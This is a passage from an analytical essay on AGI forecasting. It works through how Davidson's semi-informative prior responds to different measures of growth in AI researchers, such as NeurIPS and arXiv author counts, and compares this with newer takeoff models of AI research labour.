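The choice of headcount measure can change whether the elite appears to have grown faster or slower than the field. The number of NeurIPS authors grew by about 25% a year between 2009 and 2025, which is faster than the 9% growth in Stanford HAI's count of AI papers but slower than the 34% growth in AI authors on arXiv. An analyst can avoid some of this problem by measuring the elite and the field from the same source over the same years, as with the arXiv growth rates of 33% and 19%, but those cover only four years of growth.

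## Putting an elite count into an AGI prior

Davidson's prior responds fairly weakly to growth, which limits how much an elite count can help a forecaster. Almost doubling the growth rate, from 11% to 21% a year, raises the estimated chance of AGI by less than half. The timing of the growth can matter as much as its average rate.

### How the prior works

Davidson begins with calendar years, assuming that every year of AI research since 1956 has had the same unknown chance of producing AGI. His central guess for the first year is 1 in 300, based on how long other ambitious research goals and transformative technologies have taken. Each year without AGI suggests that the problem is hard, so the estimate falls to 1 in 301 after one year and 1 in 364 after 64.

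How fast the estimate falls depends on a setting called the number of virtual successes, which Davidson mostly puts at 1. With that setting and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the estimate after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). With half a virtual success, it would be 1/(*N* + 2*n*), or 1 in 428 after 64 failures if *N* is 300.

To get the chance of AGI within the next *m* years, multiply together the chances that each of those years fails. Nearly everything cancels:

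(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … = (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives *m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*). After 64 failures, the result for the 16 years from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

Calendar years treat the handful of researchers in 1960 and the crowd in 2020 as equal efforts. Davidson's other kind of trial, the 1% rise in total researcher-years, corrects for this. He justifies it with a standard economic model of research, in which

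rate of progress = δ × *L* × *A*^φ.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects new work. As long as φ is below 1, each 1% rise in total researcher-years raises *A* by a fixed percentage, for example about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson assumes that each such rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI.

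He rejects the simpler idea of treating researcher-years as separate trials. In an exponentially growing field, treating them this way would put most of the probability into a short period. It would also leave the forecaster just as hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of failure.

The new kind of trial needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson chooses it so that a field growing at a typical rate, 4.3% a year, gets the same forecast as under calendar years. This gives each 1% rise about 1 chance in 1,270 at the start. A faster-growing field fits more trials into a year, by a factor of

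*k* = ln(1 + actual growth)/ln(1 + expected growth).

At 11% growth *k* is about 2.5, so one year of AI research counts as two and a half ordinary years. The chance of AGI in the next *m* years becomes

*P* = *km*/(*N* − 1 + *k*(*n* + *m*)).

### From a growth rate to a probability

Davidson's lowest growth figure, 3%, comes from OECD data on AI publications over ten years. His highest, 21%, comes from attendance at large conferences from 2011 to 2018. He settled on 11%, from a count of peer-reviewed papers over 20 years.

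The table compares his published results with the formula, using *N* = 300 and expected growth of 4.3%. The last column moves the starting point to the end of 2026, so *n* is 70 and *m* is 10. It assumes that AGI, by Davidson's definition, doesn't exist by then.

| Growth in researchers per year | *k* | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 (Davidson) | The same, by the formula | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
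|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 0.70 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 7% | 1.61 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 11% | 2.48 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 11% | 11.0% | 6.8% |

The only mismatch, a tenth of a point at 11%, is too small to matter.

The row for no growth needs a separate calculation, because zero growth makes *k* zero and the formula would then make AGI impossible. A group of constant size still adds to the total every year, but by a shrinking percentage. Suppose the group had done one year's work by the end of 1956. It had done 65 years' work by the end of 2020 and will have done 81 by the end of 2036. That 25% rise is equivalent to ln(81/65)/ln(1.043), or about 5 ordinary years. The earlier 65-fold rise was equivalent to about 99 ordinary years, so the chance is 5.2/(299 + 99 + 5.2), or 1.3%.

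If the group had already done more work by 1956, say 24 years' worth, the result would be 1.2%. So a forecaster who used Dongbi's top hundred to measure effort would get a probability about one-sixth of Davidson's, only because the list has a hundred places.

Most of the drop between 2020 and 2026 comes from the shorter time left before 2036. With growth of 11%, the 16 years from the end of 2026 have a 7.7% chance of AGI, only slightly below the 8.0% for the 16 years after 2020. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines several kinds of trial, fell similarly, from 8.0% to 4.6%, when he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

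Faster growth has a limited effect on *P*. If the number of researchers has grown quickly since 1956, the field has already failed in many more trials, which makes each further trial look less promising. *P* can't exceed *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is 12.5% at the end of 2026, however large *k* becomes, and growth of 50% a year gives only 9.0%.

Recent arXiv growth rates are 33% for very productive authors and 19% for all authors. It would be rash to apply them to the whole period from 1956 to 2036, but doing so would give an 8.1% chance of AGI by 2036 at the 33% rate and 6.6% at the 19% rate. The choice of first-trial probability makes a much bigger difference. At 11% growth, a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 gives 8.3%, while 1 in 1,000 gives 2.1%.

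The researcher-year rule also has only 30% of the initial weight in Davidson's central estimate. The rest goes to calendar years, computing power and the possibility that AGI is impossible. A change of three percentage points in the researcher-year result would therefore move his overall estimate by about one point.

### What the prior leaves out

Davidson asks what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. This person would know nothing about what AI can do, including that an AI system had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT. The 5% in the table is therefore a starting point, which anyone who has followed AI since 2020 should update with what they know.

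In 2022, Epoch AI listed this omission as a weakness that made the prior's near-term probabilities too high, since the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Evidence about capabilities now supports higher probabilities. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in 2026. The model projects current growth in computing power and algorithms, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. That level of automation isn't the same as AGI, but anyone who finds the projection even half convincing should put the probability of AGI by 2036 far above 5%.

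### When the growth happened

The formula assumes one growth rate from 1956 to 2036, and no elite series comes close to covering that period. Davidson's headcounts had the same gap, so for two of his growth estimates he took a recent number of researchers and assumed there had been ten in 1956. A count of 22,400 published researchers in 2019 then implies growth of 13% a year, and an estimate of 200,000 from the Chinese company Tencent implies 17%.

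The same method works for NeurIPS authors. Going from an assumed ten people in 1956 to 25,677 in 2025 requires average growth of 12% a year, close to Davidson's 11%. Assuming fifty people in 1956 lowers the average only to 9.5%. At 12%, the formula gives a 5.2% chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2026.

But the growth was far from steady. NeurIPS had about 700 authors in 2009, so the number grew by roughly 8% a year up to then and by 25% a year afterwards. Following that path and adding up the researcher-years gives these results:

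| Growth in authors after 2026 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 25% a year | 10.1% |
| 11% a year | 7.4% |
| None | 5.5% |

Even if the number of authors never rose again, the chance would be slightly higher than with steady growth of 12% throughout. Because so much of the growth is recent, researchers are adding about 21% a year to the total by the end of 2026, compared with 11% on the steady path. That difference takes many years to fade.

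In the notes to his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson says slower growth in the past would change his results "not by too much". His example is a field that grew by 11% until 2020 and by 16% afterwards. In that case, the smaller number of past failures roughly offsets the slow start of the faster growth, because the cumulative total takes time to catch up with the yearly numbers. The jump at NeurIPS was larger and came earlier, so the total has had time to catch up.

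These results depend on several weak assumptions. Each result would rise by about a point if a hundred people of NeurIPS standard had been working in 1956. Growth of 25% a year until 2036 would mean about 300,000 authors at a single conference. The calculation also treats an author in 2025 as equal to one in 2009, though some of the increase in authors comes from larger teams and more submissions per person.

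A forecaster could avoid the missing decades by starting the count later. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. With that start and 11% growth, the chance as of the end of 2026 is 6.4% instead of 5.0%, because the count includes fewer failures. The forecaster would then need 26 years of data instead of 70, but would have to believe that failures before 2000 are weak evidence of how hard AGI is.

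### What cancels and what doesn't

A constant quality factor cancels out of the forecast, just as the size of the workforce does. If top researchers always do ten times as much as average ones and stay the same share of the field, giving them more weight doesn't change the forecast.

An exponent on the number of researchers can also cancel out. Doubling the workforce may less than double progress, because people duplicate one another's work. Replacing *L* in the research model with *L*^*v*, where *v* is below 1, accounts for this. The change multiplies the logarithm of AI's growth by *v*, but it does the same to expected growth, so their ratio, *k*, stays the same. Davidson therefore leaves *v* at 1.

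The same reasoning applies if elites grow as the square root of the field's size, as under Price's law. If they do so in both AI and ordinary research, *k* doesn't change. But if the forecaster applies the square root only to AI and still compares the result with 4.3%, *k* halves, and the chance at 11% growth in the field falls from 5.0% to 3.1%. An elite count should therefore change the forecast only if the relationship between elite growth and headcount growth is different in AI than in other fields.

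The exponent may differ between fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) expect duplication to be worse when research expands suddenly than when it expands gradually, and AI has grown unusually fast. If *v* were 0.75 for AI and 1 for typical research, the 5.0% would fall to 4.2%.

A steady change in the standard doesn't cancel out. Suppose the true elite grows by 11% a year, but a falling standard adds another 5% a year to the count. The measured growth is then 16.6% and the result is 6.2%. The forecaster would see more progress towards AGI only because conferences had become easier to get into.

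The expected growth rate causes a less obvious problem, because Davidson's 4.3% comes from Bloom and colleagues, who don't count people. They divide American spending on research and other intellectual products, including software, books and films, by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of "effective" researchers the money could hire, which rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the period starting in the early 2000s.

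This measure already adjusts for quality. If research expands by hiring less talented people, they earn less and so count for less. Davidson's 11% rate for AI comes from papers and has no such adjustment, so he compares it with an adjusted rate for research in general. Controlling for quality, as he wished to do, would have made the two rates comparable.

The error depends on how much weaker newcomers to AI are than the researchers before them, and is zero if they are equally good. If headcount grows by 11% a year while average quality falls by 2% a year, effective research grows by 8.8% a year, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.4% instead of 5.0%.

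A count of NeurIPS authors also differs from Bloom and colleagues' measure, because it gives everyone who passes the bar equal weight and everyone else none. The closest match would be spending on AI research divided by graduate pay. But AI companies spend heavily on chips, which Davidson already covers in his trials based on computing power. Pay is also an awkward measure of talent when companies compete for a few famous people. If a laboratory doubled a researcher's salary to stop them leaving, the number of effective researchers would rise even though nobody did more research.

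Even on a consistent basis, 4.3% may be too low for a typical field. It describes American research as a whole, in which large fields count most, and Davidson notes that smaller fields may grow faster. He therefore also tries 8.6%, at the high end of the individual fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. Assuming 11% growth, this lowers the chance from 5.0% to 3.2%, a larger change than most plausible corrections for the quality of AI researchers would make.

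### The available counts as inputs

A good input would cover most of the time since 1956, apply the same standard throughout, include people who don't publish, and give a growth rate that doesn't depend on how a few decisions happened to go. No elite count meets all four requirements.

| Count | Years covered | Bar over time | Coverage | Reliability of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors | 2009–2025, with gaps | Roughly a fixed share of submissions | One conference; misses secretive labs | Fair for the length of the list, but larger teams inflate it |
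| Authors of NeurIPS orals | 2018, and an estimate for 2025 | Depends on time for talks | A few hundred people | Poor |
| Authors credited with more than four papers a year on arXiv | 2021–2025 | Fixed, but for quantity | All of computer science | Rough: 16% to 46% a year |
| MacroPolo's and the Carnegie Endowment's samples | 2019, 2022 and 2025 | Same as for NeurIPS authors | Samples of NeurIPS authors | None; they measure national shares |
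| Clarivate's list | 2018–2025 | Rules and checks changed | Journals only, so very little AI | Poor |
| Dongbi's top hundred | One list for 2015–2024 | Fixed number of people | A hundred people | None; zero by design |

The NeurIPS author count is the best of these series, with at least five usable values over 16 years, but that period covers less than a quarter of the time since 1956. It would be reasonable to use the series for the recent part of a longer path, as in the calculation above, and to treat its 25% growth as closer to that of the publishing field than to that of a fixed elite.

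The arXiv count is the only one in the table with a fixed threshold that any number of people can meet. It measures quantity, but a forecaster could use it to test how much the result changes if the most productive group grows faster than the field. The other four counts should not be used in the prior.

Pooling several of these counts wouldn't help much. The 2% and 0% figures carry no information about AI researchers, so averaging them with the 25% figure only lowers the result, even though the average looks like a cautious compromise.

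### How newer models measure research labour

Forecasters have mostly stopped counting researchers across the whole field. Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates the computing power needed to automate them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 with the parameters Davidson set, and gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

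The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds on that approach. Its model of a leading AI company separates two kinds of research labour. Coding labour is the work of implementing experiments, by people or by AI. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model projects when AI will take over all of the company's coding, and then when AI's research taste will match that of the best human researcher.

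The model does not directly use the number of people at NeurIPS. Each extra coder adds less than the last, partly because experiments also need computing power. By default, doubling coding labour raises its effective amount by only about 41%. AI Futures Project also warns that labour growth could slow as companies reach the limits of recruiting, a slowdown that a long-run growth rate for researchers would not reflect.

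AI can also add to research in ways that no headcount would capture. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that automation can increase the number of simulated researchers and also let each copy of an AI system develop better research taste, much faster than a person could.

The AI Futures Model represents differences in quality between people as a spread of taste within the company. It assumes that a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and that taste follows a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under those assumptions, the top 1% of researchers have just under 3% of the total taste. On arXiv, by comparison, the most productive 0.8% of authors received credit for 11.4% of the papers in 2025.

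The model averages taste across the company, so it may well understate what the best people contribute, since they often decide what everyone else works on. The evidence on how much taste varies is also thin. One survey that the developers cite had only twelve responses. Data on top researchers could be more useful here than in Davidson's prior, but the model requires an estimate of how much better the best researchers in a laboratory are than the median, and a list of people who met a threshold doesn't provide one.
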